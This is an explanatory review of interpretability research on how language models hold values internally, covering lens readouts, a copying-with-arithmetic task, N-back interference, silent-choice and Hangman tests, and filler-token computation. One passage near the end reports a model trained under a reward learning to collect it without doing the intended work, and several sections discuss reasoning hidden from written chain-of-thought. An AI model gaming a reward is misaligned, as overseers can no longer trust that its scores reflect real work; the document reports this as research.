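Only the point about depth helps explain the painting sentence. The model goes from nine to seven within a single token, which is a sequence of steps. The output fed back into the model contains "crookedly on the wall" and nothing about the sum, so that feedback can't preserve the seven.

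Dehaene and Naccache also suggest that Claude's sense of time must be very different from ours, since all past tokens are "equally and jointly available" to attention. They are right about distance, since an attention head can read a token from a thousand words ago as directly as the last one. But availability also depends on depth, because a head can use only what earlier layers have computed about a token, even the most recent one.

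Dehaene and Naccache's most relevant proposal concerns *trace conditioning*. People and animals can learn that one stimulus predicts another without being conscious of the link if the two overlap in time. Dehaene and Naccache say the learning requires conscious access when the stimuli are a second or two apart, because something has to connect them across the gap.

Lindsey suggested a version for Claude in which the model reads sequences whose first word determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". The number of unrelated words between them varies. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word across longer gaps but did not affect its predictions when there was no gap.

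Because "violin" is still in the text, the model could retrieve it when needed instead of keeping it active in the J-space across the gap. Induction heads may also explain why the adjacent case survives. When "violin" appears again after "violin river", they can predict "river" without the J-space. To show that the model keeps a word active, we would need to find "violin" or "river" at the words in between, and then show that removing it there disrupts the prediction.

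#### Is "working memory" the right name?

It is reasonable to call the value "held" within a single token, because the residual stream can carry the value nine from the layer that computes it to the layer that subtracts two from it.

Psychologists use "working memory" for a small store whose contents a person keeps available and works on. No one has shown that language models have such a store across tokens. If the stored-value account is right, the memory is the whole preceding context, and retrieved items become usable in the J-space at each token. If the recomputation account is right, the model retains the question but not the answer. A model may therefore behave as though it had a working memory without containing anything that corresponds to one.

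### How to separate the accounts

A useful test would be to change the nine at "ook" and check the effect on the seven. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar with Opus 4.5's longer sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. To replace 21 with another value, they averaged activations over many prompts in which the intermediate had the new value, subtracted the average for 21, and added the difference to the residual stream at one layer. This changed the answer at around depth 71 but not at earlier or later layers. Replacing 42 worked at around depth 79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers.

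A researcher could also replace nine with eight at "ook". If the layers there do the subtraction, the lens should show six instead of seven, but if they retrieve an answer computed earlier, it should still show seven. The researcher would have to try every layer, because replacements in the longer sum worked only within a narrow range of depths. A replacement at the wrong layer would leave the seven in place, which would look like evidence for a stored value.

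Blocking attention would test all three accounts together. To block attention from position i to position j, a researcher sets the attention weight A_ij to zero in chosen layers and rescales position i's other weights so they still add up to 1. Gurnee and colleagues report no such test on the copying task.

The prompt should give the request to copy and the source sentence before the sum. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the model's representation of the source sentence then can't contain anything about the sum. The model can keep copying from that sentence while the researcher blocks the copy's attention to everything between the two. That includes the markers that open the model's turn, since the model could have stored the answer there as well.

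To test for a chain, the researcher would let only the first copied token attend to the sum. The later tokens should still show a seven only if there is a chain. In a second run, the researcher would let every copied token attend to the sum but block attention to earlier copied tokens. The seven should then disappear from every copied token after the first if there is a chain, and remain otherwise.

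To test whether the model retrieves a stored value or recomputes it while copying, the researcher would block the copied tokens' attention to the arithmetic problem above a certain layer, then raise that cutoff one layer at a time. At first, the copied tokens would receive too little information to represent seven. The researcher could then compare the cutoff at which seven first appears with the layers at which nine and seven form in the problem's own tokens. A cutoff below the layer where nine forms would mean that the model retrieves the problem and solves it again at each copied token. A cutoff between the two layers would mean that it retrieves a stored nine and subtracts two again each time. A cutoff above the layer where seven forms would mean that it retrieves the answer.

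## How much can be held at once

In most of the experiments so far, the model had to hold only one thing while it copied. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also includes a version in which the model copies a fixed sentence while concentrating on two things, either two unrelated concepts (such as citrus fruits and farm animals) or a concept and an arithmetic problem (such as citrus fruits and 3² − 2).

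### Two tasks during one copy

In the previous section's readouts, two concepts seem to occupy the same token, with the lens's list at "ook" alternating between citrus words and farm-animal words. A concept and an answer seem to occupy different tokens, with the fruit at "ook" and the answer at "on".

Two tokens from one sentence can't establish a pattern, so Gurnee and colleagues measured how often the two tasks' contents appear together. At depths from 67 to 92, they took the tokens where one task's content was among the lens's top ten words and calculated how often the other task's content was also in the top ten.

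This probability is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the answer appeared at only a tenth of all tokens, it would coincide with the fruit at about a tenth of the fruit's tokens by chance. Some tokens might also show held content more readily than others, which would make two concepts coincide even without interacting. The researchers used a shuffled control, looking for the second task's content in a different prompt that contained only that task's instruction. Content in one prompt can't displace content in another, so the control estimates how often the two would coincide if neither affected the other.

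| Held together | Same prompt | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a computed answer | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts therefore coincide at about the rate we would expect by chance, while a concept and a computed answer rarely do.

Pairing also affected the sum more than the concepts. The sum's answer reached the lens's top five somewhere in the response on 95% of trials when the sum was on its own, but on 72% when it was paired with a concept. The rates for concepts fell much less, whichever task they were paired with.

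This loss complicates the comparison with the control, which takes its answers from prompts where the sum was the only extra task and answers are more common. Part of the gap between 0.29 and 0.09 could therefore arise because the answer is rarer overall, rather than because the answer and the fruit tend not to appear together.

A rough calculation suggests that this part could be large. Suppose that a sentence has ten tokens and that the answer appears at each one independently with probability p. It then appears somewhere with probability

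1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which is 95% if p is about 0.26 and 72% if p is about 0.12. If the answer's rate per token fell by that much, it would coincide with the fruit at about 0.13 of the fruit's tokens without avoiding them at all. The observed 0.09 is lower, but not by much. The calculation is crude, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent and the two measurements use different cut-offs. It also matters less if we start from the answer's tokens and look for the fruit, since the fruit remains common. A better control would shuffle between prompts that all contain both tasks.

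#### Why might a sum exclude a fruit?

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that an ongoing computation excludes other content at the tokens it occupies. If they are right, this slightly favours the view that the model recomputes the answer at the copied tokens. If attention instead retrieved an already computed seven, the seven would be one more retrieved item, and it isn't obvious why it would exclude citrus fruits when farm animals don't exclude them.

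There are more mundane explanations, though. A sum can fill several places in a top-ten list with words like "answer" and "equals", leaving fewer for fruit. Number words might also behave differently from other words. A useful check would be to ask the model to think about citrus fruits and the number seven, with no sum. If seven and the fruit still didn't appear together, the calculation couldn't be the reason.

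Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* that language models can perform several distinct tasks, learned from examples in the prompt, in a single inference call. Those tasks are all relevant to what the model is about to write, whereas neither the fruit nor the sum helps it copy a sentence.

### Twenty-five vectors, six words, or one or two

The copying experiment shows that two concepts can fit at one token, but not the maximum number that can. Gurnee and colleagues report three figures that may bear on this limit (about 25, about six, and one or two), but they measure different things.

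The 25 is the J-space's *occupancy*, the number of lens vectors that are active at one position and layer. To estimate it, the researchers approximate the activation with a sum of K lens vectors and increase K. Since adding even a random direction would improve the approximation, occupancy is the K at which the next lens vector starts to help less than the next random direction. It is near zero in the first third of the network and levels off at a median of about 25 in the middle layers, with some variation between contexts.

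Several vectors can represent one idea. A model thinking about citrus fruits might use separate vectors for "orange", "lemon", "fruit" and "imagine", so an occupancy of 25 doesn't mean the model can hold 25 unrelated thoughts.

To count something closer to separate concepts, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and applied the lens at every comma. They counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 at any layer in the middle range. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words already read were present at any comma. This number stayed the same as the list got longer, because all but the most recent few words dropped out. Changing the top-25 cut-off didn't alter the main findings.

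The six words are spread across different depths. The single layer at depth 79 held only one or two. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the model can store different concepts in different layers, which raises its effective capacity. Nearby layers must repeat many of the same words, because the middle range contains about fourteen of the sampled layers, and one or two different words in each would total well above six.

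The single-layer count is probably more relevant for a step that combines two items, because a layer can't use a word that earlier layers represented and then removed.

Ostrow and colleagues give a reason for caution about such counts. Their theory says the J-lens favours coherent features. They varied a task in which the ideal strategy is a Bayes filter, which tracks a hidden state by updating probabilities as evidence arrives. When the changes made a feature more or less coherent, the lens's response changed as the theory predicted. A word might therefore drop out of a readout while the model still represents it, but less coherently.

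#### Why eighty animals seem to fit

When all 80 words belong to one category, by contrast, nearly the whole list is present within the first few words, including words the model hasn't read yet.

Even a single "shark" was enough for the lens to show "whale" and other sea-related words. After eight animals, animal words dominated the readout whether or not they had appeared in the list. The model has recognised the category, and the lens shows words that belong to it, including words the model hasn't seen and so can't be remembering.

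The scoring also makes the number look larger. Only 25 words can be in the top 25 at any one layer, so a count near 80 is possible only because the researchers combine layers. Some of the counted words may also be guesses about what comes next, since the next word after a comma in a list of animals is probably another animal.

A change of category clears the list quickly. In one example, eight colours followed eight animals, and the readout was mostly colour words after the first colour. The same pattern appeared with four blocks of 20 words, each from a different category. Each category appeared in the readout at the start of its block, stayed until the end, and disappeared within the first few words of the next block.

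Within a block, individual words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them. Words seem to drop out more because a new topic begins than because many tokens have passed. This may help explain how "orange" can appear at a copied token well after the instruction. However, the two situations differ because the instruction to think about citrus fruits still applies throughout the sentence about the painting, whereas representing animals is no longer useful once the list moves on to colours.

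### When the items are still in the prompt

The *N-back task* shows that language models have trouble with short lists, even though an animal that disappears from the readout is still in the prompt and attention can go back to it.

In the N-back task, a person or model sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In the 2-back version, the second "t" in "t, k, t" is a match. The second "r" in "r, t, k, r" isn't, because the first "r" is three places back. A repeat at the wrong distance is called a *lure*.

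Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave this task to 15 open models ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each sequence had 24 letters. The prompt included solved examples and the correct answer for every earlier letter in the sequence, so the model never had to build on its own mistakes.

Gong measures performance with *d′* ("d-prime"), which describes how well a model separates matches from non-matches. It can be written as

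d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of matches that the model calls matches, the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it calls matches, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2. Guessing gives 0. Unlike plain accuracy, d′ doesn't reward a model for saying "no match" most of the time.

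The median d′ fell from 2.57 for 1-back to 0.91 for 4-back and 0.52 for 6-back. Most false alarms came from lures. In the 2-back task, the median model classified 79% of lures one place from the target as matches, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

#### Finding the letter and using it

These errors have two main explanations. The *precision* account is that attention can't pick out the letter N places back sharply enough, so the model also reads a neighbouring letter. Gong and Zhang had earlier proposed that attention causes the limit, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*. The *interference* account is that attention reaches the correct letter, but information about other letters corrupts the decision.

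To compare them, Gong identified the attention heads that matter most for the task and checked where they attended when a model missed a true match. On 84% to 93% of misses, depending on N, the correct letter's line received at least as much attention as either neighbouring line. On many of these misses, the heads' output already favoured the wrong answer, while on others it favoured the right answer but later layers did not preserve it.

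On more than 90% of false alarms on lures, a neighbouring line received more attention than the line N places back. Gong argues that heads that attend to earlier copies of the current letter should produce this pattern, since on these trials the matching letter is at the lure. To avoid the error, the model needs to represent how far back the matching letter was.

The models do compute whether an item is a match or a lure. A linear probe on the residual stream could separate the two almost perfectly at its best depth. Gong measures this separation with the *AUC*, the probability that a random match gets a higher score than a random lure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the 2-back task, the median AUC was 1.00 for the probe and only 0.63 for the model's own preference between the two answers. The probe also correctly identified 95% of the lures that the model had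 called matches. The model seems to make little use of this information when it answers.

#### Sharpening attention or removing distractors

Gong then changed the models' activations in several ways, for N from 2 to 4. This gave 43 combinations of model and N, after excluding two where performance was already close to chance.

| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
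| Remove half of the distractors' letter content | +0.60 |
| Remove all of the distractors' letter content | +0.46 |
| Remove a random set of directions of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter content | −1.54 |
| Replace the ten most important heads' outputs with their averages | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |

Gong divided a head's scores by 0.67 before the softmax to sharpen its attention. If two positions have scores of 2 and 1, this changes their weights from 73% and 27% to about 82% and 18%.

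To remove letter content, he found the directions that distinguish the 20 possible letters. Then, for each new letter, he reduced the component along those directions for every earlier letter except the target. This makes each distractor's identity less distinct but leaves its position intact. Halving the component raised d′ in 42 of the 43 cases. False alarms fell from around 20–30% to about 10%, while hits hardly changed.

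Testing random directions checks that the improvement doesn't come from just any change of this kind. Removing the target's letter shows that the model needs these directions to do the task. The two tests on heads confirm that the heads Gong found matter.

A simple model of the decision shows why removing distractors can help so much:

d′ = (S + β) / √(σ_D² + σ_z²)

Here S is the signal from a real match, and β is the average effect of the distractors, which is negative when lures make non-matches look like matches. σ_D² is the variance that distractors add, and σ_z² is the variance from everything else. With invented figures of S = 2, β = −1 and both variances equal to 1, d′ is 0.71. Halving the distractors' content halves β and divides σ_D² by four, which raises d′ to 1.34. Sharpening one head removes only that head's share of the distractor content. The model doesn't explain why removing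 half of the content worked better than removing all of it.

The experiment is good evidence that distractors matter, but the gain of 0.60 probably overstates how much they hurt a model's performance. The intervention spares only the target, which also marks it as the correct letter. Even a model that only checked whether the current letter had appeared recently would improve, because the lures would look weaker. Gong acknowledges that the method requires knowing the target and uses it only as a causal test.

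Gong also tried an earlier intervention from *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which suppresses a single direction related to letter identity at the positions where the model answers. It raised d′ by a median of 0.11. The comparison with sharpening is also uneven, because Gong sharpened only three heads but removed letter content at every layer. But when he changed the sharpness of all heads at once, sharpening was the best setting in only 2 of 30 cases, so more sharpening probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

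#### A limit that training could remove

Xiong and colleagues (not the group behind *Everything Everywhere All at Once*) found that a two-layer transformer can learn to do working-memory tasks perfectly. Pretrained language models nevertheless get worse as the number of items grows, and their errors lean towards recent items. These models mix several items in overlapping representations and then have to suppress the irrelevant ones, rather than copying the relevant item straight from the context.

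The precision account does seem to apply to Gong's small model with a single attention layer, which got worse as N increased. The decline disappeared with a second layer and a suitable way of encoding position. One layer can fetch the letter from N places back, and the next can compare it with the current letter. The much deeper pretrained models have enough layers to do this, so their difficulty probably comes from what they learned during training, not from their architecture.

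Interference also affects retrieval in larger models. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models with between 0.6 billion and more than 600 billion parameters. Retrieval accuracy fell with the logarithm of the amount of interference, so each doubling of interference lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. The decline showed no sign of levelling off.

### Visible letters and an unwritten seven

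In n-back tasks, the letters stay visible in the prompt, so a model can't fail because they are no longer available. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* makes a related distinction between maintaining information and manipulating it. Keeping inputs in the context greatly reduces limits on maintenance, but representations can still interfere when the model has to manipulate the information.

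The seven in the copying task is different because it never appears in the text. If the model stores it, attention might retrieve it much as it would a letter, and the 3, the 2 and the nine could interfere. If the model recomputes it, there is no stored seven to retrieve. A missing seven could therefore mean that the model didn't finish the calculation, failed to retrieve the result, displaced it with the fruit, or represented it in a form the lens can't read.

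The measurements differ as well. N-back has correct answers, so a low d′ means the model does the task badly. In the copying task, nothing in the output depends on the seven, so a fall from 95% to 72% is a change in what the lens shows. The six unrelated words in the list experiment also aren't comparable to the six places in 6-back, because the first is a count of words in a readout and the second is how far back the model has to look.

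Gong's method suggests a test for the copying task. Researchers could remove the citrus content at the copied tokens and see whether the answer's rate rises from about 72% back towards 95%. An equally large change in a random direction would serve as a control. If the rate rose, the citrus content would be interfering with the seven at those tokens. If it stayed near 72%, the drop might arise earlier, for example while the model reads the two instructions.

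## Whether the model can report or use the value later

Suppose the model has finished copying the sentence about the painting and the user asks for the value of 3² − 2. An answer of "7" is little evidence that the model represented the value while copying, because the expression is still in the prompt and the model can calculate the value when asked. To show that an earlier state matters, researchers have to change that state and see whether the answer changes, or find a task where the text alone can't supply the answer.

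### Naming a chosen item

The simplest test of whether the model can report the value involves no copying. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. Gurnee and colleagues used fourteen categories and applied the J-lens at the last token before the name. For sports, "Soccer" appeared strongly in the J-lens output at a late layer, and the model answered "Soccer".

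The lens is derived from how activations affect the output, so some agreement between the lens and the answer is inevitable. The researchers therefore also did a coordinate swap, which exchanges the strengths of two concepts' lens vectors and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. When they swapped "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every token, the model answered "Rugby". Swapping in randomly chosen items that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers also reliably moved those items towards the top of the ranking.

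They then tested whether any representation of rugby would have the same effect. They split each item's concept vector into its J-space component (here a sum of 16 lens vectors) and the remainder. Swapping the J-space components put the new item among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 88% for the raw lens vectors and 5% for the remainders.

The researchers rescaled every change to the same size. The J-space component typically has only about a quarter of the concept vector's length, so rescaling strengthens it about four times as much as the remainder. The 59% and the 5% therefore measure how effective the two directions are at equal strength, not how much each normally contributes.

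The remainder's 5% fell to zero when the researchers clamped the relevant lens coordinates, fixing them at their values from an unmodified run. They conclude that even this small effect passes through the J-space. But near the output, the lens vector for "Rugby" points in almost the same direction that the unembedding matrix uses to score that word. If the clamp extended to those layers, it would have blocked the word even if the effect had bypassed the J-space.

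The swap also covered every token, so it doesn't show whether the model selected soccer while reading the request or only when answering.

### Reading back an injected concept

A second experiment separates the two moments. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it detected. They began its reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model had to name something. When nothing was implanted, its most likely answer was "elephant". The lens already showed "elephant" at a comma in the user's message, which suggested that the model's answer might be coming from that position.

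To test this, the researchers added the lens vector for a different concept, such as "lightning", to the activations on the user's message. The model named the injected concept on most trials. It didn't write "lightning" earlier in its reply, so the vector wasn't just making the word more likely everywhere. The J-space components of concept vectors worked nearly as well as raw lens vectors, while the remainders of the concept vectors produced few reports even at several times the strength.

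This is the experiment in which removing the broadcast heads sharply reduced the rate of correct reports. The text never mentions lightning, so the model must be able to retrieve and name a concept that exists only in its earlier activations. It would need to do the same with a stored seven.

However, the researchers supplied the concept and searched for the strength that worked best. A seven that the model computed itself might be much weaker. The researchers also started the model's reply with a claim of detection, so the experiment tests whether the model can retrieve the concept, but not whether it notices that anything is there.

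### Choosing a number or a word in silence

In *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this question through models' behaviour, without looking at activations. They gave 17 models a conversation in which the user asks the assistant to silently choose an integer from 1 to 10 and the assistant confirms that it has. In separate trials, they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number.

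If p_i is the share of "yes" answers for number i, a player who really has a number and answers honestly should give

p_1 + p_2 + … + p_10 = 1

Seven of the models had a total of zero because they always answered "no". Llama-3.1-8B's total was closest to one, at 0.98, and one version of GPT-4o reached 1.085. The models' "yes" answers were most often for the number seven.

A total of one doesn't show that the model chose a number, though, because a model that said "yes" at random a tenth of the time would also score one. The GPT-4o result looks like a coincidence, since the same model's total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. A stricter test is whether the model says "yes" to the same number on nearly all 200 trials and "no" to the others. A transformer's activations depend only on the text so far, and every trial began with the same text, so a stored number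 should be the same each time.

A total of zero also doesn't show that no number was present. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were estimating how likely a guess is to be right, and a one-in-ten chance favours "no". A model could do that while also representing a number, such as seven, that it doesn't use. Similarly, the models in Gong's N-back study made little use of information that a probe could decode almost perfectly.

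In another test, the researchers asked the model to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 173 of 200 trials. When the researchers named the object in every question, it still contradicted itself on 158, so forgetting the object can't explain most of the failures.

#### Hangman

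In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had models choose a secret word and respond to guessed letters. After four turns, they split the conversation into branches. In one branch, they asked the model for its word. In the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fitted the letters so far, and one was the word the model had revealed in the first branch. To pass, the model had to say "yes" to that word only.

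Four open models each played 50 games and passed 2% to 12% of them. When they could keep their private written reasoning from turn to turn, they passed 82% to 98%. One of the failing models often confirmed several candidates, and another tended to reject them all.

These reasoning models can write down a word privately before replying. In the ordinary condition, the researchers deleted this private writing between turns, so the model lost any written record of the word. If the model processes the conversation again without that text, it also loses any activations computed from it.

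Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no model working from the public conversation alone can answer consistently with a secret while the conversation still fits more than one. Suppose that "lake" and "game" both fit. The guess "k" is correct for "lake" but not for "game", and the model's input is the same in either case, so its answer can't be right for both.

The proof shows that the model can't answer correctly for every secret someone else might assign to it. It doesn't rule out a model that always picks "lake" after the same opening message. Such a model would use only the public text and answer consistently, and other words would still seem possible to the player. The low scores are therefore evidence of what these models do, but the proof doesn't show that the task is impossible for a transformer.

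#### A name without a choice

A model can name an item without having chosen it beforehand, which helps explain these failures. Suppose "lake", "game" and "tale" all fit the letters so far. When the user asks for the model's word, the model gives each some probability and the selection step picks "lake", though it could have picked "tale" from the same activations. The word is chosen only when the user asks, even though the answer sounds like a memory.

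The lens evidence seems to point the other way. In the seven prompts that asked for a silent choice, the item the post-trained model later named already ranked at or near the top of the lens output while the model read the request. Both findings can be true. If a model nearly always answers "elephant" when asked for an animal, "elephant" may be active from the start, and the model will probably give the same answer later without having stored a decision. In Hangman, many words are suitable, and the model may have no such default answer.

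An intervention could test whether the model stored a choice or just tends to give one answer. Researchers could intervene only on the user's request, swapping "elephant" for another animal, and then ask yes-or-no questions about each animal in separate branches. If the model had stored a choice and used it, it should answer "yes" for the new animal instead of the elephant.

### Can a model compute during meaningless text?

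Copying the painting sentence gives the model about ten extra token positions between the sum and any later question. The model runs all its layers at each position, so in principle it could work on the sum while copying. Research on *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer, tests whether models benefit from such positions.

Filler tokens, such as dots, give the model room for more parallel computation but don't allow a longer chain of steps, because passing a value from one filler token to the next still uses up a layer. Written reasoning avoids this limit because each written result enters the network again at the first layer.

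*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small transformers can learn to use filler tokens when trained to do so. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler tokens than without them.

Some language models now do better when given filler text. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that adding counting text such as "1 2 3" raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on competition maths problems that it had to answer immediately. Repeating the problem had a similar effect. Redwood's follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2 hop and 3 hop*, found that both methods also help with questions that require chaining several facts.

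Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on 1,000 problems per task, with ten solved examples in each prompt. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. Five of the models show how much the effect varies:

| Model | Multi-step arithmetic, without → with filler | Four-digit multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
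| Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

*Think Fast* (2026) added between 10 and 1,000 counting tokens and found no overall effect across its benchmarks. Adding between 1 and 50 extra copies of the problem moderately improved results for GPT-5.4 and the Opus models. Each copy repeats the problem as well as adding positions, so the improvement may not come from the extra positions alone.

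A gain from filler doesn't always mean that the model worked on the problem at the filler positions, either. In one test on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to any earlier text, and the gain remained. Those positions had no access to the question, so the gain can't have come from a partial answer stored there.

#### What the filler positions contain

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides the best evidence that models sometimes compute during filler. The study covers two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to add a number to a numerical fact, such as 93 to the age at which Mozart died. With 100 or more filler tokens, DeepSeek's accuracy on this task rose from 54% to about 72%. On chains of equations, where the model has to work out each value from the prompt, filler dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31%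 to 61%. Filler placed before the question didn't help.

When the model had to add two facts, the logit lens showed the first fact in the early dots and the second in later ones. The total appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both facts still appeared but the total did not.

To test whether the model uses these values, Brauer and colleagues took 500 pairs of questions with the same added number but different facts. Later tokens read the key and value vectors saved at the dots, so the researchers replaced one question's vectors with the other's. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. A low rate of complete switches is expected, because the model could still read the original question. The same method also worked for the chains of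 equations, where the other answer rose from about 236th to 15th.

On the sums of two facts, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first fact was readable produced 93% of the effect of transplanting all the dots. Transplanting the other 41 positions had little effect.

So a transformer can compute a value at a position whose text is unrelated to it, and later positions can use that value. This suggests that the stored-value account is possible, though here the value is stored in the filler rather than in the instruction. The filler doesn't have to come from the prompt. When the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 wrote 25 dots itself, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2%.

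#### From dots to a real sentence

None of these studies tested a model's answer to a sum after having it copy an unrelated, meaningful sentence. Unlike writing dots, which is easy, copying takes up some of the model's attention and fills its activations with the meaning of the words. Meaningful filler can also disrupt the calculation task. Lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication to near zero, often because the model abandoned the short answer format.

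Baherwani and colleagues came closer to testing this in a training experiment. They gave Qwen3-235B two maths problems in one prompt and rewarded it for answering the second, with penalties that encouraged it to work on the second problem while writing about the first. The model learned to get the reward without doing so. Under one reward, a single random token worked as well as all its reasoning about the first problem. But the model could also write out reasoning for the second problem, so it had little need to hold any values internally.

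Another experiment tested whether Opus 4.5 could use a result before writing it. The prompt told it to multiply two numbers but write "N/A" if the product was odd. Filler raised its success on odd products from 33.5% to 44.5%. This isn't strong evidence that the model held the product, because a product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, which the model can determine from their last digits. When the rule depended instead on the product's remainder after division by three, filler made no significant difference.

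A direct test would give the model a sum that it often gets wrong, then have it copy the painting sentence and answer immediately afterward. The comparison would be the same prompt without the copying. Researchers could also stop the model from attending to the expression when it answers, while still letting it attend to the copied words. If the model still answered correctly more often than chance, it would have to be using information stored in or after the copied sentence.

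### Why writing down the steps helps

Gurnee and colleagues also removed J-space content from Sonnet 4.5 while it did fourteen tasks. They found the ten most active lens vectors at each token, across a band of layers, and removed the activation's component along each vector. They kept the vectors for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would affect its reasoning more than its ability to write an answer.

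On one task, the school maths word problems of GSM8K, the model was tested both with written steps and answering directly. Its scores held up substantially better with the written steps. The researchers' explanation is that once the model has written an intermediate result, it no longer has to keep it in the J-space, because it can read the result from the text when producing later tokens.

This difference is probably due partly to the rule that spared likely next tokens. If the model is about to write "nine" as a step, "nine" is a likely next token, so the ablation doesn't remove it. In a direct answer, the model may need the nine even though "nine" is never a likely next token, so the ablation can remove it.

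Other evidence still makes their explanation plausible. When Brauer and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 write out its steps on the equations, each value became readable just before the model wrote it. With dots as filler, the values were spread over the dots. In a number puzzle by Huang and colleagues, the model had to silently choose four numbers and rearrange them over several turns so that two matching numbers remained. The older DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 2.7% of attempts when it answered directly and 32% when it wrote out its reasoning.

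The ablation should impair silent arithmetic during copying about as much as it impairs direct answers, because the model can't write "nine" anywhere without spoiling the copy. The copying task wasn't one of the fourteen tasks.
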